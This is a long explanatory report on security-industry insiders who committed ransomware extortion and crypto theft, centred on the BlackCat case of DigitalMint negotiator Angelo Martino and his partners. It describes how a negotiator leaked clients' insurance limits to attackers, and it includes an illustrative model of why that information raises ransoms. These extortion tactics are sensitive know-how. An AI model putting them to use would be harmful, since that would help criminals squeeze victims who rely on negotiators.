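# Security professionals at legitimate firms who turned to cybercrime

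## The jobs, the access they bring, and how ransomware extortion works

Companies pay security professionals to keep intruders out of their computer systems and to limit the damage when someone gets in. A few of these professionals have committed the crimes they were hired to fight. Three men from the US security industry, for instance, pleaded guilty in 2025 and 2026 to an extortion conspiracy that used the ransomware of a gang called BlackCat, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty*. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key.

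This report covers people who worked at a legitimate security firm, or in a security job at another company, and whom the authorities have accused of running or assisting intrusions or extortion. Selling an employer's exploit code to a buyer who may use it counts as assisting. Owners of security firms are included if they took part. The report also covers people accused of deceiving ransomware victims, because they wrong customers who came to them for help. Greig (2026) reports in *Florida ransomware recovery CEO indicted for allegedly paying hacker ransoms* that US agencies have put more pressure on the ransomware recovery trade in recent months. Sham firms that criminals set up as cover are excluded because they never had honest clients to betray and offer real employers few lessons about hiring. Since an accusation does not establish guilt, it matters whether each person has been charged,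 has pleaded guilty or has been convicted.

### Four jobs and what comes with them

Incident response is the work of containing an intrusion, finding its cause and restoring systems, and companies often hire a firm to do it. Responders need access to the machines they search, so clients commonly give them administrator rights, which let a person read, change or switch off almost anything on a network. Responders also learn how the intruder got in, which the client may badly want to keep quiet. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a study based on 69 interviews with responders, insurers, lawyers and others, points out that a cause such as neglected software updates can come up in a lawsuit against the victim. Lawyers who direct these investigations therefore often tell responders not to produce formal reports, so some of what a responder knows about a client's weak points may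 never be written down.

A ransomware negotiator is a specialist whom a victim hires to bargain with the attackers over the ransom. The job doesn't require access to the victim's network, but it gives the negotiator information about the victim, most importantly the limit of its insurance policy and the most it is willing to pay.

Penetration testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The work can be technically hard to tell from a crime, but it is legal because the system's owner has agreed to it, under a contract that sets out which systems the testers may touch. Testers use working attack tools and finish with a list of ways into the client's network, some of which the client may take months to close.

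Exploit researchers look for flaws in software and write exploits, code that uses a flaw to break into or control a system. Some work for the software's maker or for a firm that tests defenses, and others work for companies that sell exploits to governments. Their most valuable product is the zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed, or an exploit for one. A zero-day is worth most while it stays secret, and a thief can copy the exploit file without removing the original.

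Someone who misuses access that an organization gave them for their work is usually called an insider. The term fits a responder who abuses a client's administrator rights, or a negotiator who passes on a client's insurance policy limit. It fits much less well for a penetration tester who breaks into a company that never hired them or their firm, because the tester is using only skills practiced at work, which an employer can't revoke as it could a password.

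AI companies now also have to decide which firms, and which people inside those firms, to trust. Their models can do part of the work of a penetration tester or an exploit researcher, but the companies train them to refuse much of it. Trusted access programs let approved users get help with security work that the models would otherwise refuse.

### From intrusion to payment

In 2026, ransomware attackers often get into a victim's systems by logging in. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), from Coveware, a firm that negotiates for victims, ranks phishing and other ways of tricking staff as the most common way in among the cases the firm handled in the second quarter. Many of the intrusions looked like ordinary sign-ins or routine administration.

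The attackers then copy data, usually before they lock anything. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Coveware's parent company, reports data theft in 76% of that quarter's cases. Theft gives attackers leverage even over a company with good backups, which can restore its files alone but cannot stop a gang from publishing customer records on a leak site, a web page that gangs keep for the purpose. Some groups now skip encryption altogether, a shift that Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes as well under way by the third quarter. But attackers still encrypted data in 56% of attacks in a survey by the security company Sophos (2026).

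The victim then calls for help, starting with the insurer's hotline if it has cyber insurance. According to Woods and colleagues, a law firm typically answers and recommends responders from the insurer's panel, a list of firms whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. Panel firms commit to prices in advance, typically about 30% below market rates in the study's sample. In many cases the lawyer, not the victim, signs the contract with the response firm, mainly to keep the findings confidential. One interviewee described a regular arrangement in which one firm investigated, a second negotiated and a third handled the payment, so a victim may share its secrets with several firms it didn't choose.

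Supervision of those strangers is fairly light. Woods and colleagues found that insurers tend not to follow each claim closely, relying on verbal reports and leaving daily oversight to the lawyers. One negotiator told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that insurers "just process claims when the entire process is over". That can still be consistent with the hotline if insurers influence who gets the work and then stay out of the negotiation. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, recommends that insurers demand written evidence of negotiation strategies and outcomes, which suggests that such records are not routine.

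The bargaining usually takes place in a live chat window that the hackers provide, according to Fortune (2021). The victim and the negotiator's employer may be able to read the chat, as they could in one that CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* quotes from court records. They cannot read messages sent through another channel. Talks typically last from several days to a week or two, according to the threat intelligence company Intel 471. The attackers set deadlines and frequently extend them, and they often decrypt a few files for free to prove that they can. Victims who never mean to pay may still negotiate to gain time for the investigation, get proof of what the attackers hold, and check the backups, according to *What Does a Ransom Demand Look Like?*, a guide from the security company Group-IB.

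Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, break the process into six decisions:

1. The attackers choose between a fixed price and an invitation to bargain.
2. The victim decides whether to reply.
3. The attackers decide whether to offer a discount.
4. They settle how large it will be.
5. The victim pays or refuses.
6. The attackers, once paid, either keep the deal or come back for more.

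The study tested this model on 481 attacks on organizations between 2019 and 2023, drawn from police files and the records of a response firm, and on 237 negotiation chats from 23 gangs. In chats of ten messages or fewer, no victim received a discount or paid. In chats of more than 100 messages, 86% of victims got a discount, with a median of about 66%, and nearly 46% paid. The longer chats may not have caused the discounts, since a victim who has already decided to pay has every reason to keep negotiating. In the police and response-firm records, by contrast, talks that ran for more days were less likely to end in payment.

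Those records also suggest that when a response firm took part, victims were more likely to negotiate and attackers were more likely to offer a discount. The study found that a firm's involvement had no significant effect on the size of the discount or on whether the victim paid. Working backups mattered far more to whether victims paid, since those who could restore everything were much less likely to do so.

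Suppose a ransomware victim would pay up to $3 million to get its systems back, and the attackers would accept as little as $500,000. Both sides prefer any price in between to no deal, and the price they agree on depends largely on what each believes about the other. If the attackers learn that the victim would pay $3 million, they have little reason to settle for much less. Much of a negotiator's value to the client comes from keeping that number hidden, and a dishonest negotiator could help a gang by revealing it.

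Insurance seems to influence how much ransomware victims pay more than whether they pay. RUSI found evidence that attackers steal victims' insurance policies during the intrusion and use them to set higher demands. In the data of Meurs and colleagues, insured victims received smaller discounts on the ransom. Neither study supports the stronger claim, made by critics of cyber insurance, that it causes victims to pay who otherwise would not. RUSI saw no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay, and Meurs and colleagues found no sign of an effect on whether victims paid.

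A victim that agrees to pay normally needs another intermediary, a money services business, which transmits funds for others. It checks that the gang is not under US Treasury sanctions, then obtains and sends the cryptocurrency, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The victim gets a decryption key, a promise to delete the stolen data, or both. The victim can test the key but cannot confirm that the data has been deleted. When police broke into the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found data that the gang had promised paying victims it would delete, Coveware reports. Keys are more dependable, but they sometimes fail. Of the 119 paying victims that Meurs and colleagues studied, three never received a key and eight received one that at first worked only partly or not at all. At least nine faced a further demand for money.

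Most victims who bring in a negotiating firm now refuse to pay. Coveware reports that nearly 80% of its incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. Among those who did pay, the median was $400,000 and the average about $1.03 million. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21% of the 29 cases handled by GuidePoint Security, which also negotiates for victims, ended in payment in the same quarter, at an average of $321,000. Only about six clients paid, so that average means little. Sophos reports a much higher payment rate, 48%, but only for organizations whose data the attackers had encrypted. Coveware's cases include many companies that faced only a leak, and these have less to gain from paying than companies locked out of their own systems.

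### The gang, the affiliate and BlackCat

The people who break into a company often didn't write the ransomware they use. Under ransomware-as-a-service, a gang lends its ransomware and payment site to affiliates, the people or groups who carry out the attacks, in return for a share of each ransom. The security news site Krebs on Security (2023) reported that affiliates of BlackCat and similar gangs generally kept 60 to 80% of the ransom.

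This division of labor makes it easier for a security professional to turn to crime. An affiliate can break into a network, find what is valuable and take it without having to write ransomware or run a leak site. The affiliate's work is close to what a penetration tester does for a salary and what an incident responder reconstructs after an attack. A corrupt negotiator needs only a way to contact the attackers.

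BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, used this model. It appeared in late 2021 and recruited from older gangs, including DarkSide, whose attack on the Colonial Pipeline had caused fuel shortages across the United States. In December 2023, the Justice Department ranked BlackCat second in the world among ransomware services and explained that its developers maintained the ransomware and websites while affiliates chose and attacked the victims. By September 2023, the FBI had counted more than 1,000 compromised organizations, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023). Affiliates had demanded over $500 million and received nearly $300 million, according to FBI figures in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI warn critical infrastructure sector of ALPHV Blackcat ransomware*.

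In December 2023 the FBI disclosed that it had infiltrated BlackCat. It seized several of the gang's websites and gave victims a decryption tool that the Justice Department later estimated had saved them about $99 million in ransoms. BlackCat responded by raising the affiliates' share to 90% and dropping its restrictions on attacking hospitals. Krebs on Security (2024) reported that on March 1, 2024 a cryptocurrency address that researchers had linked to the gang received about $22 million, apparently from the health-care company Change Healthcare. An affiliate then complained on a criminal forum that the gang had kept the whole sum, and that he still had the stolen data. Less than three months after the FBI's disclosure, BlackCat announced that it was closing and blamed the authorities. Fabian Wosar, a ransomware researcher at the security firm Emsisoft, concluded that the gang's leaders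 were running off with their affiliates' money.

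## Security staff who attacked other companies in their own time

In May 2023, a Florida man named Angelo Martino obtained an affiliate account with the BlackCat ransomware gang. His day job was negotiating for ransomware victims at DigitalMint, a US incident response company. He shared the account with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at Sygnia. Over the next six months, the three men attacked five US companies. All three pleaded guilty, and a federal court in Florida has sentenced them to prison.

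Two documents filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida give the fullest account. In the *Indictment* (2025), a grand jury charged Goldberg and Martin and referred to Martino only as "Co-Conspirator 1". The *Factual Proffer* (2026) sets out facts that Martino and the prosecutors agreed the government could prove at trial. Goldberg and Martin did not sign it, and it differs from the indictment on a few points, including a major one.

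### One account, five companies

BlackCat's developers vetted would-be affiliates before letting them use the ransomware. Each affiliate then got a login to the panel, a private website where affiliates managed their attacks. According to the proffer, the gang's administrator typically took 20% of a ransom and the affiliate 80%. The three men accepted those terms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Plead Guilty to Targeting Multiple U.S. Victims*.

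Neither court paper explains how Martino passed the vetting. But he had been in private contact with BlackCat since about April 2023, when he began selling it information about DigitalMint's clients. That contact probably made it easier to get an account a month later.

The five attacks ran from May to November 2023:

| Company attacked | When | Ransom demanded | Ransom paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device company, Tampa, Florida | May 13 | About $10 million (indictment) or $1.38 million (proffer) | $1,274,781 |
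| Pharmaceutical company, Maryland | May | Amount not given | None |
| Doctor's office, California | July (indictment) or June (proffer) | $5 million | None |
| Engineering company, California | October | $1 million | None |
| Drone manufacturer, Virginia | November | $300,000 | None |

The medical device company negotiated the demand down by 87% if the men opened at $10 million, but by less than 8% if they opened at $1.38 million. The two figures could both be correct if $10 million was the opening demand and $1.38 million a later one, but prosecutors have not reconciled them in either paper. The "approximately $1.2 million" payment in the Justice Department's announcements and the "nearly $1.3 million" in press reports are the same sum, rounded in different directions.

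Prosecutors have also given different dates for the conspiracy. In its announcements, the Justice Department says the attacks began in April 2023, a month before the first attack described in either court paper. According to the proffer, the three began using ransomware against victims "in or around 2022", but it describes no attack from that year. The grand jury dated the conspiracy from May 2023 to April 2025. The end date is well after the last attack and falls in the month the FBI seized cryptocurrency from Martino's home.

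The gang took about $255,000 of the ransom, leaving roughly $1.02 million. According to the Justice Department, the men split this three ways and laundered it. An equal split would have given each about $340,000, close to the $342,000 that Goldberg and Martin each agreed to forfeit, according to CyberScoop's *Former incident responders plead guilty to ransomware attack spree*. *Case Closed* (2025), on the blog Breached.Company, puts the forfeiture at $324,123.26 each. Goldberg told the FBI that his share was $200,000, which suggests that the split was uneven, that some of the money was lost, or that he understated his share.

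The four companies that refused to pay still suffered damage, as Martino agreed in the proffer. The doctor's office perhaps suffered the most. A senior Justice Department official, announcing the sentences, said the men had gone "so far as to cause the leak of patient data". The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations* adds that the leak included patients' photos. It cites the indictment, which does not mention photos, so the detail needs a better source. Goldberg and Martin accepted in their plea agreements that their crimes had caused losses of more than $9.5 million, CyberScoop reported. That is over seven times the ransom they collected.

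### Did they attack their own clients?

The court papers don't support some outlets' reports that Goldberg and Martin used BlackCat against organizations that had hired them for help. Daily Security Review's *Sygnia Responder, DigitalMint Negotiator Sentenced for BlackCat Role* is one such report.

The best evidence is in the prosecutors' proffer, which covers ten victims. It records that each of the first five hired DigitalMint (called "Company 1") and that Martino negotiated for them. For the other five, the companies in the table above, neither the proffer nor the indictment mentions a client relationship with DigitalMint or Sygnia. Prosecutors had good reason to mention one, since attacking a client would have made the crime look worse.

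DigitalMint told CyberScoop, for *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat*, that the charged conduct took place outside its systems and that the conspirators had not accessed client data as part of it. DigitalMint has an obvious interest in that being true, and its statement doesn't cover Sygnia's clients. The only evidence that their data wasn't accessed is that the court papers don't mention it. Prosecutors have not accused either firm of knowing about the attacks.

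The mix-up between the two groups of victims is understandable. The medical device company is "Victim Company 1" in the indictment and "Victim 6" in the proffer, where "Victim 1" is a hospitality company that Martino betrayed. Each group also includes a medical business that paid. The medical device company paid the three men $1.27 million in 2023, and a medical company that had hired DigitalMint paid about $213,000 after a separate attack that October. Martino admitted helping BlackCat extort his five clients, but the charges against Goldberg and Martin concerned only the five companies in the table.

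Daily Security Review also reports that the two men received 20% of the ransoms. They paid 20% to the gang and kept the rest.

Some of the prosecutors' wording at the time of the guilty pleas may have added to the confusion. According to CyberScoop, they said the two men had abused a position of trust "or used a special skill" to help commit or hide the crime. The phrase about a special skill also fits someone who attacks strangers.

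### From the FBI interview to prison

FBI agents interviewed Goldberg and seized his devices on June 17, 2025. According to Breached.Company, he at first denied involvement, then told the agents that a co-conspirator had recruited him to "try and ransom some companies". He said he had done it to get out of debt, according to an FBI affidavit reported by CyberScoop. Paganini (2026), in *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling*, adds that Goldberg admitted helping to launder the ransom and feared spending his life in prison.

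Ten days after the interview, Goldberg and his wife flew from Atlanta to Paris on one-way tickets. They stayed in Europe until September 21, when he took a flight from Amsterdam to Mexico City. Authorities arrested him on landing, and Mexico deported him to the United States. The FBI later said it had tracked him through ten countries. (A form attached to the indictment dates his custody to September 22, 2023. The year is evidently a slip for 2025.)

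The grand jury indicted Goldberg and Martin on October 2, 2025, on three counts. The first, conspiracy to extort, covered all five companies. The other two, extortion and intentional damage to a protected computer, concerned only the medical device company. The three counts together carried up to 50 years in prison. Authorities arrested Martin on October 14, and he pleaded not guilty. A court released him on a $400,000 bond and barred him from cybersecurity work while he awaited trial. Goldberg stayed in custody because he had already fled once.

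Both men changed course within three months and pleaded guilty to the conspiracy count alone, which cut the maximum sentence to 20 years. Breached.Company dates the pleas to December 18, and the Justice Department announced at the end of the month that the court had accepted them. Prosecutors agreed to recommend lighter sentences if the men fully disclosed their offenses and committed no more crimes.

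On April 30, 2026, Judge K. Michael Moore sentenced each of them to four years in prison. The date comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*, issued that day. The department's later announcement about Martino, *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, gives May 1, probably in error. CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison* notes that the two men received the same sentence even though only Goldberg had fled.

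Martino had pleaded guilty two weeks earlier, on April 14. His plea covered both the attacks and the betrayal of his clients. In July he was sentenced to 70 months in prison.

### How much did their training help?

Prosecutors put a lot of weight on the men's expertise. One cited their "high-level cyber skills", and another their "specialized cybersecurity knowledge". Their training plausibly helped, since a negotiator, for example, learns which threats make victims pay. But neither court paper describes how the men got into any of the five networks or why they chose those companies, so the public record doesn't show whether the break-ins took unusual ability.

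The two professional negotiators and the incident response manager got ordinary results. One of their five victims paid, an average of about $255,000 per company attacked. The FBI's figures for all BlackCat affiliates average somewhat under $300,000 per organization. Five attacks are far too few for a firm comparison, but these figures don't suggest that the three had a large advantage over the gang's other affiliates.

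BlackCat gave its other affiliates the same tools, but the men's jobs may have given them useful contacts. Martino dealt with BlackCat for a living, and he found at least one of his partners in the same trade. This explanation is weaker for Martin, because the Justice Department says DigitalMint hired him only after the conspiracy had begun.

The five clients whose confidential information Martino passed to BlackCat paid about $75 million in total, nearly 60 times what the three men extorted with the affiliate account. Those clients may have been richer companies, and some would have paid without his help, so his leaks did not cause the whole difference.

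### The Dutch volunteer

Pepijn van der Stap worked for Hadrian Security, a Dutch company that tests its clients' defenses. He also volunteered at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose members look for security flaws on the internet and warn the affected organizations for free. In November 2023 an Amsterdam court convicted the 21-year-old of breaking into companies, extorting them and laundering the proceeds, and sentenced him to four years in prison, with one year suspended.

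Van der Stap stole data from companies in the Netherlands and abroad and threatened to publish or sell it unless they paid. Dutch police arrested him and two other suspects in January 2023. Police said the demands usually exceeded €100,000 and in one case reached €700,000. Some of the data leaked even after victims paid.

In this case, the work and the crime used very similar skills. Volunteer disclosure and data theft both start with finding a stranger's exposed system, and differ in what the finder does next. His work probably made him better at extorting companies over stolen data, but plenty of people have done that without ever holding a security job.

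### Thefts presented as bug bounties

There is stronger evidence that professional skill mattered in the case of Shakeeb Ahmed, a senior security engineer at an international technology company. In July 2022 he stole about $9 million from Crema Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and about $3.6 million from Nirvana Finance, another cryptocurrency business. He exploited flaws in their smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money according to fixed rules. Far fewer criminals could have done this than could have rented BlackCat's ransomware, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan pointed out that Ahmed's professional experience included analyzing smart contracts and auditing blockchains.

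Ahmed then offered to return all but $1.5 million of Crema's money if the company did not go to the police. Nirvana offered him as much as $600,000 as a "bug bounty", the reward that companies pay researchers who report a flaw. He asked for $1.4 million, they did not agree, and he kept everything. Nirvana then closed. Ahmed pleaded guilty to computer fraud in December 2023, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison in April 2024.

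The case of Jonathan Spalletta, who was convicted in October 2026 over thefts from Uranium Finance, another cryptocurrency exchange, also involved a sham bug bounty. A real bounty rewards someone for reporting a flaw under rules the company has set. A thief who takes money and then asks to keep part of it is charging the company for the return of its own property, even if both sides call the payment a bounty.

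Spalletta fits this group less clearly than the others. He is usually described as a "cybersecurity consultant", which could mean that he worked for a security firm, freelanced for honest clients, or had neither an employer nor clients. If he had neither, companies can learn little about hiring from his conviction.

### Earlier cases

Security workers were committing crimes on the side long before ransomware gangs began recruiting affiliates. Max Butler, a security consultant in California, was an exceptionally able hacker whose early work had earned him respect among security researchers. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to breaking into US military computers and received 18 months in prison. After his release he stole payment card data on a huge scale and ran an online market for it. He pleaded guilty again and was sentenced in 2010 to 13 years. John Schiefer, a security consultant in Los Angeles,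 pleaded guilty in 2008 to crimes that involved infecting as many as 250,000 computers and stealing account passwords, and received four years. Many people outside the security industry were committing similar crimes at the time.

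## Negotiators and responders who used a client's ransomware crisis against the client

Five clients asked DigitalMint, Martino's employer, for help after BlackCat affiliates attacked them between April and October 2023. While negotiating for them, Martino told the gang about their insurance and negotiating positions in return for a cut of the ransoms, which totaled about $75.25 million. He apparently had no prior connection to the companies he attacked with Martin and Goldberg.

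### Two conversations at once

Martino conducted his official negotiations in BlackCat's live chat. DigitalMint and the client usually received copies of the chat, according to the proffer he signed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

He communicated privately with the gang through a messaging app and a second chat window on BlackCat's site, the "intermediary chat", which only he and BlackCat's negotiators and affiliates could open. The name suggests that the gang built it for go-betweens, but it isn't clear whether anyone else who negotiated for victims used it.

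The proffer quotes his private messages in only one of the five cases, a September 2023 attack on a hospitality company. An affiliate had copied the company's data and encrypted its servers. The double negotiation then went roughly like this:

1. In private, Martino advised the affiliate to search the stolen files for the company's insurance policy. He explained that the insurer was approving only small amounts, and told the affiliate to keep refusing offers until he found out the maximum.
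2. He also suggested what the affiliate should write next, including a mention of the insurer by name.
3. In the chat that his client could read, Martino wrote that the company was losing money and that $17 million would put it out of business. He offered $1 million.
4. The affiliate turned this down, told the company to contact its insurer and added, "we know how much you can pay".
5. Back in private, Martino reported that the client "absolutely needs the decryptor", the tool that would unlock its files, and suggested threatening to delete it. He wrote that the client wanted to raise its offer and the insurer was resisting.
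6. The company eventually paid about $16.48 million.

Anyone who checked the visible chat would have found little wrong with it, because an honest negotiator might also have pleaded poverty and opened with a low offer. The affiliate's knowledge of the insurance probably didn't expose Martino either, because gangs are known to steal insurance policies during intrusions and the client could assume this one had too.

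If $17 million was the full demand, the company got about 3% off. In the longest negotiations that Meurs and colleagues studied, the median discount was about 66%. We can't tell from one case what an honest negotiator would have achieved for this company, but you would expect a result this close to the asking price if the attackers knew they could hold out.

The five clients differed enormously in what they paid:

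| DigitalMint client | Attacked | Ransom paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | April 2023 | $26,793,000 |
| Hospitality company | September 2023 | $16,484,000 |
| Financial services company | October 2023 | $25,660,000 |
| Retail company | October 2023 | $6,100,000 |
| Medical company | October 2023 | $213,000 |

CyberScoop and the security company Bitdefender say all five payments came between April and September 2023. If the proffer is correct, those dates are wrong, because three of the attacks came in October. That month Martino and his two partners also attacked the California engineering company, so he was representing some ransomware victims while extorting another.

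For the other four clients, the proffer gives only an outline. Each time, Martino passed confidential information and directions to BlackCat before the two sides had agreed on a price, and the gang paid him. Malwarebytes' *The inside job that cost ransomware victims millions* reports that Martino told DigitalMint he was sending the attackers one client's offer, but secretly told the attackers that the client would pay $2 million more. The client paid the extra money.

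It is less clear whether Martino had any part in the original attacks on these five clients. Thaler (2026), in *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations*, writes that he "helped plan" them. The proffer, which Martino signed a month later, attributes each attack to one or more BlackCat affiliates and describes his role only from the negotiations onward. DigitalMint told Thaler that he hadn't referred the clients to the firm, and that most of its work comes from insurers, lawyers and other response firms. This is some evidence against the idea that he picked the victims and then arranged to become their negotiator.

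### What a victim's limit is worth to an attacker

A hypothetical example shows why BlackCat would pay for this information. Suppose an attacker has many victims, and the most each would pay is equally likely to be any amount from $2 million to $20 million. The attacker can't tell which victims would pay more, so it makes them all the same take-it-or-leave-it demand.

A demand of *d* million dollars succeeds whenever the victim's limit is at least *d*, which happens with probability (20 − *d*)/18. The attacker's expected income per victim, in millions, is therefore:

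*d* × (20 − *d*)/18

Because *d* and 20 − *d* always add up to 20, their product is largest when they are equal. The attacker's best demand is therefore $10 million. About 56% of victims accept it, so the attacker expects about $5.6 million per victim.

Now suppose an informant reveals each victim's limit. The attacker demands exactly that amount and every victim pays. The average limit is $11 million, so the attacker's expected income nearly doubles.

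If 18 victims have limits spread evenly over the range, then without the informant, the ten who can pay at least $10 million each pay $10 million, for a total of $100 million, and the other eight pay nothing. With the informant, the richer ten pay an average of $15 million and the poorer eight an average of $6 million, for a total of $198 million. Roughly half of the gain comes from charging richer victims more, and the rest comes from charging poorer victims amounts they can pay.

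The informant doesn't need to know exactly how much the victim would pay. If the attacker learns only that the victim's limit is between $14 million and $20 million, it can demand $14 million and be sure of getting it, which is $4 million more than it would have demanded without this information. Knowing the victim's insurance policy limit could narrow the range in this way even before anyone has decided how much to offer.

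The example probably exaggerates the value of a leak, because real gangs haggle and learn something about a victim's limit from its offers, unlike the attacker with a single fixed demand. It also leaves out the advice that Martino sold BlackCat along with the information, some of which was meant to raise the limit. The hospitality company's limit depended partly on what its insurer would approve, and threatening to destroy the decryptor gave the company a reason to press the insurer for more.

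BlackCat also had to decide whether to believe him. Paying him a share of the ransom gave the gang some reason to trust him, because he earned less if he gave them too low a figure and risked earning nothing if the figure was so high that talks collapsed.

### Why $75 million is not the loss he caused

Nobody knows what the five clients would have paid with an honest negotiator, though some news reports treat the whole $75.25 million as money that Martino took from them. Some would probably have paid something, since they had lost access to their systems and had hired a firm whose services included arranging payment. The hospitality company had already offered $1 million and, by Martino's own account, wanted to offer more.

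Thaler points out that the charging document doesn't give the opening demands, which would help in estimating how much Martino's leaks cost the victims. The clearest evidence of a specific loss is the $2 million in the case that Malwarebytes describes. The true total could be far higher, reaching tens of millions of dollars if all five would otherwise have got discounts near the median in the Meurs study. But their payments were unusually large, and there is no good reason to assume that the median applies to them.

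BlackCat had an informant inside some of its most valuable negotiations. American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators* cites an analysis by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which found that the gang received about $395.3 million from 2022 to 2024, more than any other gang it identified. The ransoms from Martino's five clients equal 19% of that sum, though the real share could be smaller because the Treasury figures may not include every payment.

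Cyber insurers routinely reimburse ransoms, but Thaler could not confirm how much of the $75.25 million they had covered. Insurers that had approved DigitalMint's involvement may have borne some of the loss.

### Seventy months, and $10 million in assets

Martino pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to extort, which carried up to 20 years in prison. He asked for 24 months, according to Engadget's *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*. On July 9, 2026, a federal judge in Miami sentenced him to 70 months, followed by three years of supervised release. His sentence was 22 months longer than those Martin and Goldberg received for attacking only victims who were not their clients.

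Prosecutors called him a "double agent" in their sentencing memo and described his crime as the abuse of a "fiduciary-like relationship", CyberScoop reported. A fiduciary has a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. The qualifier "like" matters because a ransomware victim relies on its negotiator about as heavily as on its lawyer, but negotiating is a much younger trade without the same licensing and professional discipline.

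The FBI seized about 90 bitcoin, 8,000 monero (another cryptocurrency) and smaller holdings from Martino's home in April 2025. Martino had spent proceeds on two houses in Nokomis, Florida, a 1999 Nissan Skyline, an off-road vehicle, a boat and a food truck. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims* puts the seizures at $10 million.

That figure may leave out the houses, which aren't in the department's list. CyberScoop values them at about $2.1 million together. DataBreach.com's *Ransomware negotiator stole at least $10M while selling out his own clients* (2026) values the cryptocurrency alone at about $9.2 million. The cryptocurrency and houses together come to more than $11 million, close to the $12 million CyberScoop reported in March.

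Martino may have made less than the $10 million that DataBreach.com treats as a minimum, because the price of bitcoin roughly tripled between September 2023 and the seizure. If he got all 90 bitcoin that September, they were worth only about $2.4 million at the time. According to the proffer, he received "millions of dollars" from his two schemes, but his percentage of the clients' ransoms isn't public. Most of the money probably came from betraying clients, because an equal share of the one ransom he collected with Martin and Goldberg would have been only about $340,000.

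Seizing Martino's assets does not automatically repay his victims. The court scheduled a separate hearing for September 17, 2026, to decide how much restitution he owes, but there appears to be no public report of the outcome. Engadget, citing Ars Technica, reports that he must also give up 10% of his pay after prison to compensate victims.

If the court counts the ransoms in full, the two sources of money will cover only a small part of what he owes. The $10 million is about 13% of what the five clients paid, and a tenth of a $100,000 salary would add $10,000 a year. The court may also have to divide the restitution between clients and insurers, since US law allows restitution to an insurer that has already compensated a victim.

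### How negotiators are paid

Thaler asked DigitalMint whether it had compensated the clients. The firm declined to answer directly or to discuss its fees, and said it had handled any commercial matters with the clients themselves. The fees matter because under some arrangements a negotiating firm earns more when its client pays a larger ransom.

Firms in this business can charge by the hour, set a fixed price for the case, or take a percentage of either the ransom or the reduction they negotiate. There don't seem to be good public figures on how common each arrangement is. Insured victims often have little say in the fees, since the firms on an insurer's panel agree to their prices in advance.

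The table below uses invented fees and ransoms to show how the incentives differ:

| Firm's fee | Demand $10 million, ransom $3 million | Demand $10 million, ransom $6 million | Demand $20 million, ransom $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% of the ransom | $150,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 10% of the reduction | $700,000 | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |

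A firm that charges a percentage of the ransom earns twice as much if the client pays twice as much. A firm that charges for the reduction earns more by negotiating a $6 million demand down to $3 million, but it earns even more if the gang inflates its opening demand. If a gang that would have demanded $6 million opens at $20 million and settles for $6 million, the firm can charge for a $14 million reduction that saved the client nothing. A dishonest firm could arrange the inflated demand with the attackers.

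A fixed fee avoids both problems, but it gives the firm little financial reason to keep haggling once the client is ready to pay. Hourly billing rewards long negotiations, which may not suit a client whose business is at a standstill. A firm that charges a fixed fee for negotiating could still take a percentage for buying and sending the cryptocurrency, which would again give it a reason to prefer a large ransom. DigitalMint offers both services, but told Thaler that it kept them strictly separate and that only three executive founders could start a transfer.

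Changing the firm's fees would have done little to stop Martino, because BlackCat was paying him a percentage of the ransom regardless of what DigitalMint charged. Even a 5% share of the hospitality company's payment would have been more than $800,000, which an employer can't easily match with a salary or bonus. Fee rules are better suited to the more ordinary problem of a firm that breaks no law but doesn't try very hard to lower the ransom.

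### What DigitalMint says it has changed

DigitalMint mainly says that Martino deceived it too. According to the firm, he hid his private messages, its controls detected nothing unusual in his negotiations, and no organization can eliminate the risk of a dishonest insider. It also points to his background check. Prosecutors have not alleged that DigitalMint knew what he was doing.

According to the firm, negotiators already needed approval from the client, its lawyers and its insurer for everything they sent to attackers. Managers, lawyers and insurers could also see case activity and chat logins. These measures were a sensible way to stop a negotiator from making an unauthorized offer, but they didn't stop Martino because the messages that hurt his clients went through channels that none of these people could see.

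DigitalMint has since required its staff to conduct all negotiations on a cloud platform that keeps a full log, and co-founder Don Wyper now oversees every case. It also told Thaler that it was working with the Department of Homeland Security on a registry of negotiators.

The logging has the same weakness as the old approval rules. DigitalMint believes Martino probably used his own devices for the private messages, and a platform can't record what someone types on a personal phone. A registry could help keep a convicted negotiator from quietly finding another job in the trade, though it wouldn't have flagged Martino in 2023 unless somebody had already caught him. Wyper's oversight seems more promising, especially if it includes comparing results across cases. A client paying almost the entire demand is a good reason to ask questions, though it isn't proof of wrongdoing, since some gangs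 won't lower their price and some victims are desperate.

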